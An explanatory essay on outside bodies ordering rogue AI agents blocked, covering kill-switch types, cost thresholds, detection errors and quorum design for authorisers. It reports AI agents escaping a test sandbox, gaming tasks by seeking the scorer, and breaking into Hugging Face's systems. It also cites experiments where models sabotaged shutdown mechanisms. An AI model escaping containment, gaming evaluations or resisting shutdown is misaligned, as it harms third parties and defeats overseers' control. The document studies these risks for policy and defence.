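# Emergency orders to block AI agents, and the risks of central kill switches

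## What it means to order an AI agent blocked from outside

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that takes actions over many steps, using tools, accounts and other software. For example, an agent can log in to a supplier's website and order a pallet of timber, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) attributes this difference to agents' direct access to code, files, browsers and outside services, which they use with little human involvement. When an agent goes wrong, it may harm people who have no dealings with its operator and no way to switch it off.

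A block order, one answer to that problem, is a binding instruction from a body outside an organisation to cut off one named agent running on that organisation's systems. A full shutdown is much broader because it stops a whole model or service, not just one agent that uses it.

Suppose a furniture maker runs a purchasing agent that compares prices, writes to suppliers and places orders. The agent starts trying thousands of passwords on a timber supplier's order system. Someone may have hijacked it with instructions hidden in an invoice, or it may have chosen the attack itself as a way to get a discount. In both cases it is a rogue agent, meaning one that acts outside what its operator authorised. The supplier can defend its own systems, as the model-sharing platform Hugging Face did in July 2026 when it stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. But the furniture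 maker's agent would still have its credentials, the passwords and keys that let it use accounts and services, and could attack other suppliers.

The furniture maker can take those credentials away because the agent runs inside its AI domain, meaning the systems an organisation controls and where it sets and enforces the rules for agents. But the furniture maker may not know that it needs to. A response network is one or more outside bodies that detect dangerous agents and coordinate action across many domains. It might be a government agency or an alliance of security firms, and it can connect complaints from several suppliers that reveal little on their own. An instruction from the network to cut the agent off is a block order if the furniture maker has no right to refuse it.

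### From warning to order

The response network's mildest option is to share a warning. It sends the furniture maker the evidence, and the company decides whether to act on it. Even a warning can have legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, Perez notes, an organisation using a system that the Act classes as high-risk must suspend its use once it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, and a credible warning could give it that reason. A purchasing agent would probably fall outside that class, so the furniture maker could keep using it despite the warning.

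A request goes further because it names a specific action, such as suspending an agent tonight and confirming when it is done, but the company may still refuse. Security firms, internet registries and service providers cooperated voluntarily in this way against Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Containing it took many organisations, and any that were pushed too hard would have left. A participant quoted by Perez recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

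An order, unlike a request, gives the recipient no choice. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. According to Perez, the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements. That same month, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied. Both cases concerned whole models, so neither was a block order in the sense used here, but they show that a request and an order can look similar from outside while resting on quite different powers.

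The main legal change is that refusal becomes a breach. The company's own reading of the evidence no longer decides whether it blocks the agent, and it usually has to comply before its objections are heard. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that is not yet law, a company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours of an order but would have to obey in the meantime. Responsibility for mistakes should also shift toward whoever issued the order, since the error began with them, whereas a furniture maker that acts on a mistaken warning is largely responsible itself. Perez finds that the AI laws now in force mostly don't settle who is liable for a wrongful stop.

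The issuer also needs legal authority, and knowing about the danger does not provide it. Under American workplace-safety law, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory can tell the employer and the workers, and can recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court, but only a judge can order the work to stop. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is not practicable. A response network could resemble either arrangement, so even one that is very good at finding rogue agents might have to persuade somebody else to issue the order.

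An order also has to be much more exact than a warning. "Something on your network is attacking timber suppliers" is useful as a warning, but if it were an order, the company could not tell what would count as obeying it. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), says the issuer has to work out where the incident originates, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that mechanism, how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The guide calls whoever has technical control of the stopping point the "intervention owner" and warns that this may not be the technology's developer or owner. For example, the furniture maker might rent its agent from a software firm that runs it on another company's cloud. An order to the furniture maker would then cover only the part it controls.

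An order can also block more than it names if the recipient has no way to apply it narrowly. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on July 1, nearly three weeks later. The same could happen on a smaller scale at the furniture maker. If ten of its agents share one login, and the only quick way to block one is to cancel that login, an order to block one agent will stop all ten.

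### Four things called a kill switch

A kill switch is any mechanism for stopping an AI system quickly. The term covers at least four arrangements, and people who argue about "AI kill switches" often have different ones in mind.

In the most familiar case, an operator stops its own agent, and no outsider has a say in the decision. Companies already sell tools for this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that targets the resources agents need to keep running. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a red button on the agent's dashboard that triggers a "hard stop", which ends the agent's network connections, shuts down its software environment and revokes its keys.

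Under a block order, an outsider decides when the agent must be stopped, and the operator presses the same button it would use on its own initiative. This relies on the operator having a working button, which it may not, and being willing to use it. Perez examined incidents in which an AI system caused harm and nobody stopped it, although a stop was conceivable. Among the autonomous systems in that group, 30 lacked a technical means of being stopped and five lacked a legal one. Only six of the 30 were software agents (most of the rest were vehicles and robots), so the figure is weak evidence about purchasing agents in particular. It does suggest that a power to give orders will achieve little unless someone also requires operators to build the means to carry them out.

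An outsider can also stop the agent without the operator's help. A cloud company can switch off the server on which the agent runs, or an internet provider can drop the agent's traffic. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers a drastic version, in which authorities shut down a data centre that is running a rogue AI. This works even if the operator refuses to cooperate or is the attacker, but it also stops a great deal of unrelated software running in the data centre. Direct action can be narrower, and Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of temporarily blocking a single internet address. However, an outsider choosing between a narrow stop and a broad one often knows less than the operator about what else each would disrupt.

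The last arrangement is a signal meant to make the agent stop itself. It would take the fewest resources of the four if it worked reliably, but the evidence suggests that some agents resist shutdown and others stop too easily. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some of them sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those were contrived tests on models from 2025 or so, and the comparable rate in a separate set of realistic, harmless scenarios was about 16 per cent. In a case that Perez takes from Shapira and colleagues, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

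Perez distinguishes the model at the core of an agent, which only produces text, from the ordinary program that turns that text into actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. The program needs credentials to act, so anyone who revokes them or cuts the connection stops those actions whatever the model writes next. Because the block does not depend on the agent's willingness to comply, the order goes to the company and not to the agent.

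The same study gives a rough idea of how often people have used each arrangement. It covers 1,213 incidents in a public database of AI harms, and the system was interrupted in only 241 of them. Private organisations made 76 of those interruptions voluntarily, typically by withdrawing a product. Agencies ordered 58 and courts 41, so outside orders were together the largest group. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34 systems, and a technical cut-off inside the system stopped the remaining 32. Perez has no separate category for signals to the agent. Two language models did the first round of coding, and only about a tenth of the incidents involved autonomous systems, so the numbers mainly reflect how institutions have dealt with chatbots, deepfakes and scoring software. Still, ordering an operator to stop is an established practice, though it is newer to aim the order at one agent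 among many, fast enough to matter.

### Kurishita's response network

Jon Kurishita set out the idea early and explicitly in *DPL* (2025), a chapter in a self-published series on AI safety. Kurishita is a retired cyber-security engineer living in Japan, according to a profile on the forum LessWrong. Kurishita reports no trials of the design, and the plan for putting it into practice begins with a proof of concept inside a single organisation or a small consortium.

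The design starts from AI domains, which Kurishita defines as physical, logical or organisational perimeters inside which agents run under one set of security and ethical policies. A single person's devices can form a domain, and so can a cloud provider's whole service, with its customers' smaller domains nested inside it. The Global Rapid Response and Intelligence Network, which Kurishita compares to an immune system, works between the domains. It consists of specialised AI agents stationed, with permission, inside domains, internet providers and cloud companies. These agents look for rogue agents, circulate descriptions of known ones ("digital antibodies") and try to steer rogue agents into a domain that can quarantine them.

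The Federation of Ethical Agents, whose members are also AI agents, supervises the network and authorises its strongest measures. Approval to block an agent would therefore come from other AI agents. In the chapter on the Federation, Kurishita justifies this by arguing that human oversight is too slow, does not scale and is open to manipulation. Kurishita mentions outside authorisation only as a possibility, for extreme steps such as disabling or deleting an agent.

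The network is meant mainly to supply information to the domains, though it may ask them for logs. It has no authority over a domain's internal operations "without the explicit consent of the domain administrators". In exceptional circumstances, however, the network's agents "may issue commands to an AI Domain" with the Federation's authorisation, for instance to block communication with a specific rogue agent. Kurishita calls this a last resort. The design requires near-unanimous agreement in the Federation to neutralise an agent, but it gives no voting threshold for commands to a domain.

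These two rules conflict when a domain refuses a command. Kurishita does not say whether the command would still bind the furniture maker's administrators if they refused to cut off the purchasing agent, which would give the network authority without consent, or whether it would be only a request.

Each way of reconciling the rules has a drawback. Joining the network might count as advance consent, so that a command would bind members much as a contract does. But a company could then leave when it disliked an order, which was the Conficker coalition's difficulty, and the network couldn't command companies that had never joined. Alternatively, the consent rule might protect only what happens inside a domain, so the network could still order a domain to refuse traffic from an outside agent. Kurishita's own example fits that reading, and so does the main test for a rogue agent, which is that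 it lacks a valid identity token issued by a domain. The purchasing agent, however, belongs to a legitimate company and would carry a valid token. A power limited to outside agents would therefore do little to protect the timber supplier from the furniture maker's agent, though it would protect the furniture maker from other people's rogue agents.

The remaining possibility is that the Federation's approval overrides a refusal. That would make the order a real block order, but it would also give the network the kind of power that Kurishita rejects elsewhere in the chapter, which calls a centralised global control system "both impractical and undesirable" because it could be misused and is politically infeasible. The objection still applies when the network's agents are spread over many computers, if they all answer to one Federation.

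The software might block the agent before any administrator can decide whether to do so. In Kurishita's design, a local group of Federation members inside each domain manages the program that enforces its rules. If that group carries out a command its Federation has approved, the agent is cut off whether or not the company agreed.

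## When an outside body should be able to give the order

The furniture maker is usually the best judge of when to stop its own purchasing agent. It knows what the agent is for, it can read the logs, and it pays for any timber the agent orders by mistake. An outside body should therefore be able to overrule the company only when the harm would fall on other people and the company is unable, unwilling or too slow to prevent it.

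### Unable, unwilling or too slow

The condition about other people excludes many failures. If the agent overpays for timber or deletes the furniture maker's catalogue, the company bears the loss and can decide how much of that risk to accept. If the agent attacks a supplier, leaving it on harms the supplier, while switching it off means the furniture maker's staff have to do the buying by hand. The furniture maker therefore has an incentive to wait too long before switching it off.

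A company may be unable to stop its own agent because a hijacker has locked the staff out, or because the agent has copied itself to a rented server. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, compares agents that all belong to one organisation, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. In each successive setting, the company that deployed the agent has fewer of the useful controls. Some failures arise only when agents from different companies interact, so no single company can prevent them.

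In these cases the order has to go to someone else, such as the owner of the rented server, which requires finding the server. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists tracking down a rogue AI among the tasks that could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

An order is most useful when the company is unwilling to act. The furniture maker might doubt the evidence, need the agent to finish a large purchase, or be behind the attack itself, and another warning would change nothing. EU law already has a similar test. Perez explains that the public authority supervising AI systems under the AI Act may restrict a system only where its operator "does not take adequate corrective action".

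Slowness is harder to deal with because it has different causes. If the furniture maker's managers are still arguing about the evidence, an order ends the argument. If nobody is on duty on a Saturday night, the order will go unread like the warning, and only a block that runs automatically or that somebody else carries out would be quicker. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic "circuit-breakers", modelled partly on stock-market trading halts, for accidents in which systems interact faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher prefers a planned series of escalating steps that people authorise for an AI system that deliberately resists control.

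### The case for warnings only

Much of computer security works without an outside body that can give orders. Computer emergency response teams collect reports of attacks, work out what is happening and advise organisations on how to protect themselves, but typically leave the decision to the organisation that owns the machines. The first team opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that disabled thousands of machines on the early internet.

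The United States has gone further, but only inside its own government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives, which bind federal civilian agencies. In December 2020, after hackers had hidden a back door in SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program, CISA told those agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately and report back by noon the next day. Thousands of private companies ran the same program, but for them CISA's instructions were only advice. Because these directives apply only within the government, they are a weak precedent for commanding a private company. They do show that a central body can order a disconnection quickly when its authority is clear.

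People who think an outside body should only issue warnings can make several arguments. Companies may tell a response team about embarrassing problems partly because the team can't use the information against them, and they could become more guarded if it could give orders. The operator also knows better than an outside body what will break when the agent stops. A mistaken order can halt a business, which is worse than making somebody spend an hour checking a mistaken warning. And most companies don't want their agents attacking suppliers, so a warning may be enough to get them to act.

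That last argument is strong when the company fails to act only because it doesn't know about the problem, and in that case the outside body should send a warning first. The argument fails when the company already knows and refuses to act. It is unclear how often companies refuse. The large share of incidents in Perez's study that nobody interrupted doesn't prove that voluntary action fails. Perez doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop, and some of the incidents, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, were over so quickly that an order would also have come too late.

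### When a block is worth its cost

Even when a company won't act, blocking its agent may do more harm than good. A simple rule compares the harm a block would prevent with the harm it would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is dangerous, and *L* the average harm a dangerous agent would do to others before its operator acted. Let *e* be the share of that harm that a block would prevent, and *C* the harm the block would cause.

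If the agent is dangerous, the block prevents harm worth *e* × *L*. If the agent is harmless, it prevents nothing. The expected benefit is therefore *p* × *e* × *L*. The rule treats *C* as payable in both cases, since the people who depend on the agent lose its services whether or not the suspicion was right. The block is worth ordering when the benefit exceeds the cost:

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*eL*)

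Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is $100 million and that a block would prevent half the harm, so *eL* is $50 million. A narrow block of one agent that costs $2 million is worth ordering if the probability of danger is above 4 per cent. A full shutdown of the model behind the agent might cost $400 million, because thousands of other businesses use it. That is more than the $50 million of harm it would prevent, so on these figures it is not justified even if the agent is certainly dangerous. Nobody has measured these figures for real agents.

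The rule also covers much of the test for unable, unwilling or slow companies, because *L* includes only the harm done before the operator would act. If the furniture maker would stop the agent itself within the hour, *L* might be only $3 million, and a $2 million block that prevented half of that would cost more than it saved. The outside body's speed affects *e*. If its order arrives so late that it prevents only 4 per cent of the original $100 million in harm, the threshold for the narrow block rises from 4 to 50 per cent.

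### Why most alerts would be false

A threshold of 4 per cent may be hard to reach when dangerous agents are rare. Suppose that 10 agents in a million are rogue, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of them but also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag about 10 rogue agents and about 1,000 harmless ones, so each alert has about a 1 per cent chance of being right.

A single alert from this detector therefore wouldn't justify even the narrow block. If the response network blocked every flagged agent, the blocks would cost about $2 billion and prevent about $500 million of harm.

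If a second check of the same quality makes its mistakes independently of the first detector, it would also flag nearly all of the 10 rogue agents but only about one of the 1,000 harmless ones. An agent that fails both checks would then have about a 91 per cent chance of being rogue, and the network would spend about $22 million to prevent $490 million of harm.

Making the two checks independent may be difficult. If both look for unusual traffic, a harmless agent running a large stock count could set off both. If the second check wrongly confirms a quarter of the first one's false alarms, the chance that an agent flagged by both is rogue falls to just under 4 per cent, which is again too low. For the same reason, requiring several people to approve the order adds little if they all read the same alert.

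A cheaper block is another way to cope with weak evidence. Suppose the network can impose a temporary hold at a cost of $400,000. This is a short block that lapses unless somebody confirms it. If the hold gives investigators time to make the second check, and so prevents half the harm, it is worth ordering at a probability as low as 0.8 per cent. A single alert would then be just enough to justify it.

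The rule stops being useful when the possible harm has no clear upper limit. As *L* grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so somebody who fears the end of civilisation can justify almost any shutdown on almost any suspicion. For the most severe class of deliberate loss of control, for example, Gruetzemacher proposes a response that includes shutting down power infrastructure and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential outcome. That might be right if the danger were real, but the framework sets aside the problem of detecting and verifying it, which would determine *p*.

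The rule also needs a value for *p*, which can't be calculated when nobody knows how common rogue agents are. If 1,000 agents in a million were rogue instead of 10, the same single alert would be right about half the time. A response network can still judge from the evidence whether the probability is clearly above or below the threshold, which is easier than estimating it exactly. A statute can avoid the estimate by listing the kinds of incident that allow an order, but the list may omit the kind that occurs.

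### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The best-documented case for testing these arguments began in mid-2026, when OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet.

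Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have hoped to learn from its systems how the exam's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face could see only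 the agents' actions and had inferred that they wanted to steal the answers, whereas METR could read their reasoning.

The table shows what each side knew at the time. Most of it relies on OpenAI's own account, because METR's investigation didn't cover how the company detected and handled the incident.

| Date in 2026 | The agents | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reach the internet through the package store | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | No reported awareness |
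| June 26–27 | Gain administrator access to the store | Traces an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required | No reported awareness |
| July 4–7 | Overload the store, which goes down | Finds the compromise, rebuilds the store, restarts cyber tests on July 7 | No reported awareness |
| July 8–10 | Reach the internet again; find Hugging Face users' credentials | No reported alert | Rejects some of their requests as coming from bots |
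| July 11–13 | Break into Hugging Face's production systems | No reported alert | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | No further significant attack on Hugging Face | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | Take over more of OpenAI's research systems | Receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the runs at 17:37 | Still doesn't know the source |
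| July 20–21 | OpenAI shuts down the test | Finds the connection, tells Hugging Face and goes public | Confirms that two stolen credentials match |

The intrusion was serious, though the known harm to customers was small. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and 13. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, along with some operational records of searches.

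The attack also moved quickly. OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By comparison, Perez lists deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting a serious incident under the EU's AI Act.

METR's counts are probably the best available, but the team spent only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. There was too much material for the team to read, so AI agents did much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's output was misleading.

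### What an order could have changed

OpenAI could stop the agents and was willing to once it understood what was happening, but it was too slow. It began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. By then almost twelve days had passed since the agents first reached the internet after the restart.

An order would have helped most on July 7, when OpenAI restarted its tests. Its staff knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. An order to keep ExploitGym paused until somebody explained the agents' behaviour would probably have prevented the break-in. Pausing a test causes little disruption compared with shutting down a public service, so the rule would have justified a pause even if danger was unlikely.

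But no outside body was in a position to give that order. The damage OpenAI had identified was to its own systems, so an outsider would have needed OpenAI to report it. The outsider would also have had to judge the danger better than OpenAI's responders, who believed they had dealt with the vulnerability. Responders had noticed the message board in June, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent even to the company's leaders responsible for incident response in early July.

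Between July 8 and 11, the agents were on the internet but had not yet run a command on Hugging Face's servers, and outsiders had only weak signs of a problem. METR reports that Hugging Face turned away some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Websites reject bots constantly, so an alert like this, on its own, is nearly always a false alarm.

During the break-in, Hugging Face could not have asked anyone to order OpenAI to stop, because it didn't know OpenAI was involved. The agents were working through a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. An order to Modal or its customer could have closed that route without anyone identifying the agents' owner. But it might only have delayed the agents, since they could also reach the internet, less conveniently, through OpenAI's package store.

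Hugging Face had ended the intrusion by July 13, but another week passed before anyone connected it with OpenAI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face said it had told law enforcement and still didn't know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI's public admission came five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies had the evidence to make the connection sooner. OpenAI held credentials stolen from Hugging Face, and the address of OpenAI's package store appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. They compared these details on July 20 and made the connection the same day.

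A response network that received both sets of evidence might have found the link sooner, and a warning would then probably have been enough. The incident therefore supports reporting and comparing information more than it supports a power to give orders. An order during that last week would mainly have protected OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents were still attacking on July 19.

An order would also have needed the right target, which was the ExploitGym test as a whole. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and only about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public. Shutting down GPT-5.6 Sol entirely would have cut off its customers and left most of the attackers running. Blocking one agent would have failed too. The most prominent coordinator gave about 20 per cent of the assignments on the message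 board at first, but only about 5 per cent by July 11, as others took over.

None of this shows what would happen if the operator were unwilling to cooperate. Schneier on Security predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. An American order might have had no force over such a company, in which case Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own defences or on cloud and internet providers that the order could reach.

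### Deciding when to escalate

A year before the break-in, researchers at the policy institute RAND had warned about the kind of decision that OpenAI's staff faced on June 27. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks also lacked a consistent approach to escalating risks to people with the authority to act.

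The Hugging Face incident did less damage than the incidents they had in mind, but the response had the same gap. The on-call staff had an alert and had traced it to the right test, but they still had to decide for themselves whether the problem was serious enough to stop the run.

The RAND team first advises governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and which signs indicate it, and researchers to develop standard tests for those signs. Somani and colleagues note that detection now depends largely on developers examining their own models, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Loss of control is even harder to detect in models that anyone can download, because people can modify and run them with little oversight.

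The team recommends that developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly. It asks governments to consider compulsory reporting of AI risks and incidents, and to set up disclosure channels and protections for employees who raise concerns. Compulsory reporting could have helped with the July 7 restart if it had required OpenAI to tell somebody outside the company that its agents had taken over an internal system.

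Developers should also prepare fast, flexible ways to contain an AI system. The team warns that ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough, and that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. This means that *e* in the earlier rule shrinks while people deliberate.

OpenAI has since adopted its own threshold. Automated monitors now read its agents' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it made that assessment in hindsight.

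The 30-minute threshold reverses the decision of June 27, because doubt now leads to a pause. That makes sense for a company's own experiments, where a false alarm delays only the company's own work. An outside body using the same threshold would be halting somebody else's business, often with less information, so it would need either stronger evidence or a block that causes little enough disruption to justify ordering it on doubt.

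## Who authorises an emergency order, and how fast

Somebody has to judge that the evidence is good enough before a response network can order the furniture maker to block its purchasing agent. If one person can decide alone, the order can go out within minutes, but that person might be mistaken, bribed or under pressure. Requiring several people to agree reduces those risks, but it also raises the chance that the network can't reach enough of them in time, for example on a Saturday night.

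### From request to approval

The timber supplier under attack should be able to report what it sees, but a competitor that wants to disrupt the furniture maker's purchasing could also file a report. The network could accept reports from anyone but let only its own analysts request an order based on them. An analyst who has spent the evening building a case is a poor judge of it, so somebody else should approve the request.

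Organisations with emergency powers don't always settle who may request their use. In April 2026 a committee at Arbitrum, a network for cryptocurrency transactions, froze a large sum of stolen money. Most of the users who replied to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) approved, but one asked whether such a freeze required a request from the authorities, and another complained that nobody had published the conditions for using the power.

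The request should contain the evidence as well as the analyst's conclusion. For the purchasing agent, that means the supplier's login records, whatever links the traffic to the furniture maker, and the result of a second, independent check. The people deciding also need to know whether anyone has phoned the company, what the block would interrupt, and whether a narrower measure would do. They should see the exact text of the order, since they could agree that the agent is dangerous and still approve an order that stops the wrong thing.

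An authoriser is a person or body whose approval an emergency order needs. A statute might name one official, while an alliance of companies might appoint a panel. A panel needs a quorum, the number of authorisers who must approve before the order is valid. If they approve with digital signatures, a company that receives the order can check that the approvals are real.

An approval should also expire soon if nobody uses it. Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026, partly because its approvals did not expire. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), any two of the five members of Drift's security council, the group with emergency and administrative powers, could make changes that took effect immediately. Attackers misled two members into signing transactions that would hand over control of the exchange. Signed transactions on the blockchain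 Drift uses normally expire within minutes, but the attackers used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely.

The law firm Travers Smith's briefing *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) describes how the attackers earned trust by posing as a trading firm, meeting Drift's contributors at conferences and depositing over $1 million of their own. By March 23 they had two signatures from members of Drift's council. Drift changed the council's membership on March 27, which cancelled those signatures, but the attackers had collected enough new ones by March 30. On April 1 they used them to take control of the exchange and drained about half of its assets in about 12 minutes.

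A block order has the same weakness if someone can use an approval signed during a drill in March to send a real order in April. It therefore needs one time limit on how long the approval stays valid before the order is sent, perhaps an hour, and another on how long the block lasts.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose, for illustration, that the network has seven authorisers. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupted, meaning that somebody else controls their decision, and an 80 per cent chance of being reachable within ten minutes. Suppose too that these chances are independent, so one authoriser being corrupted or unreachable doesn't change the odds for the others.

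If each of *n* people has a chance *q* of being corrupted, the chance that at least *k* of them are is:

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *q*ⁱ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. A quorum of one is safe only if all seven authorisers are honest, so the chance of at least one corrupted authoriser is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. For a quorum of four, there are 35 ways to choose four people from seven, each with a chance of 0.05⁴ × 0.95³. This gives about 0.02 per cent in total, and the cases with five or more corrupted people add almost nothing. Setting *q* to 0.8 gives the chance of reaching enough people in time.

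| Quorum, out of seven | Corrupted authorisers could issue an order by themselves | Enough authorisers are reachable in ten minutes | Corrupted authorisers could stop a valid order by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | about 100% | almost never |
| Four | 0.02% | 97% | 0.02% |
| Six | 0.00001% | 58% | 4.4% |

Raising the quorum from one to four removes nearly all the risk of a corrupt order and slows orders very little. Raising it to six cuts the risk from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 10 million, but the network would then fail to reach enough authorisers within ten minutes in 42 per cent of emergencies. A quorum of six also lets any two authorisers protect a rogue agent by refusing to approve the order, and there is a 4.4 per cent chance that at least two are corrupted.

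Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, needed only one verifier's approval to confirm messages from other blockchains. In April 2026, attackers got the verifier to confirm a false message and took assets worth about $292 million, according to Travers Smith. ENS DAO, which governs a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, says in the guidance for its own security council that a higher approval threshold makes coordination harder, but a lower one leaves the organisation exposed if a few signers are compromised. It suggests four approvals out of eight.

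Giving every authoriser a veto would be worse than requiring six approvals, because there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one of the seven is corrupted. Vetoes work better for decisions that can wait. The council in ENS DAO's *Security Council* exists to stop harmful proposals that voters have already approved, and it cannot start any action. In an emergency, the network could let a single objection trigger an early review of the block instead of stopping the block from starting.

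### When authorisers fail together

The figures for quorums of four and six depend heavily on the authorisers being independent of one another. Suppose four of the seven work for the same ministry, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its minister can make all four approve an order. A quorum of four then has a 5 per cent chance of failing, about 250 times the figure in the table. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* addresses this by recommending that no more than three of the council's 12 members come from one organisation or group. Since nine must approve an emergency action, three members cannot force or block one on their own.

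A quorum can fail when its members rely on the same software, even if they are honest and work for different employers. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to approve a transfer from the wallet. All of them used the same web page to do so. The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at the company that made the page, as Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes. They changed the page to display a routine transfer while the signers approved a different transaction. The signers could have checked the details on their separate hardware devices but did not.

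If there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker controls the software on which all seven authorisers read evidence and approve orders, the risk of a false order is about 1.02 per cent with a quorum of four and 1.00 per cent with a quorum of six. The larger quorum barely reduces this risk, and it cuts the chance of acting in time from 97 to 58 per cent. Giving some authorisers another way to get the evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier, would help more.

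The 5 per cent figure may be too low for a body that can halt other people's businesses, because such a body would attract capable attackers. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for the Bybit theft. In the Drift case, the analytics firm Elliptic found behaviour consistent with earlier North Korean thefts, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026).

Authorisers who have different employers and use separate computers can still face the same political pressure. Seven authorisers may all fear being the one who refused an order after a frightening attack, or the one who approved an order against a powerful company's agent. They may also all be unavailable at once, because of a public holiday or because the rogue agent has disrupted the phone service they all use. Arbitrum's *Security Council Members* asks its council to spread across time zones and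 organisations, stay contactable and take part in security drills.

### AI agents as voters

Kurishita's Federation of Ethical Agents, whose voters are AI agents, would need near-unanimity to neutralise a rogue agent. If that means six votes out of seven, collecting them from people would often be too slow, but software can run around the clock. If each AI voter were available 99 per cent of the time, at least six of the seven would be available 99.8 per cent of the time. Using AI agents therefore largely solves the problem of reaching voters.

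The voters also have to agree. Suppose the Federation has 100 voters and needs 95 votes, and each voter independently recognises a real rogue agent 95 per cent of the time. The Federation would then act against only about 62 per cent of real rogue agents. If each voter recognised them 90 per cent of the time, it would act against only about 6 per cent. Requiring near-unanimity in a large group can therefore protect rogue agents even when every voter is honest and fairly accurate.

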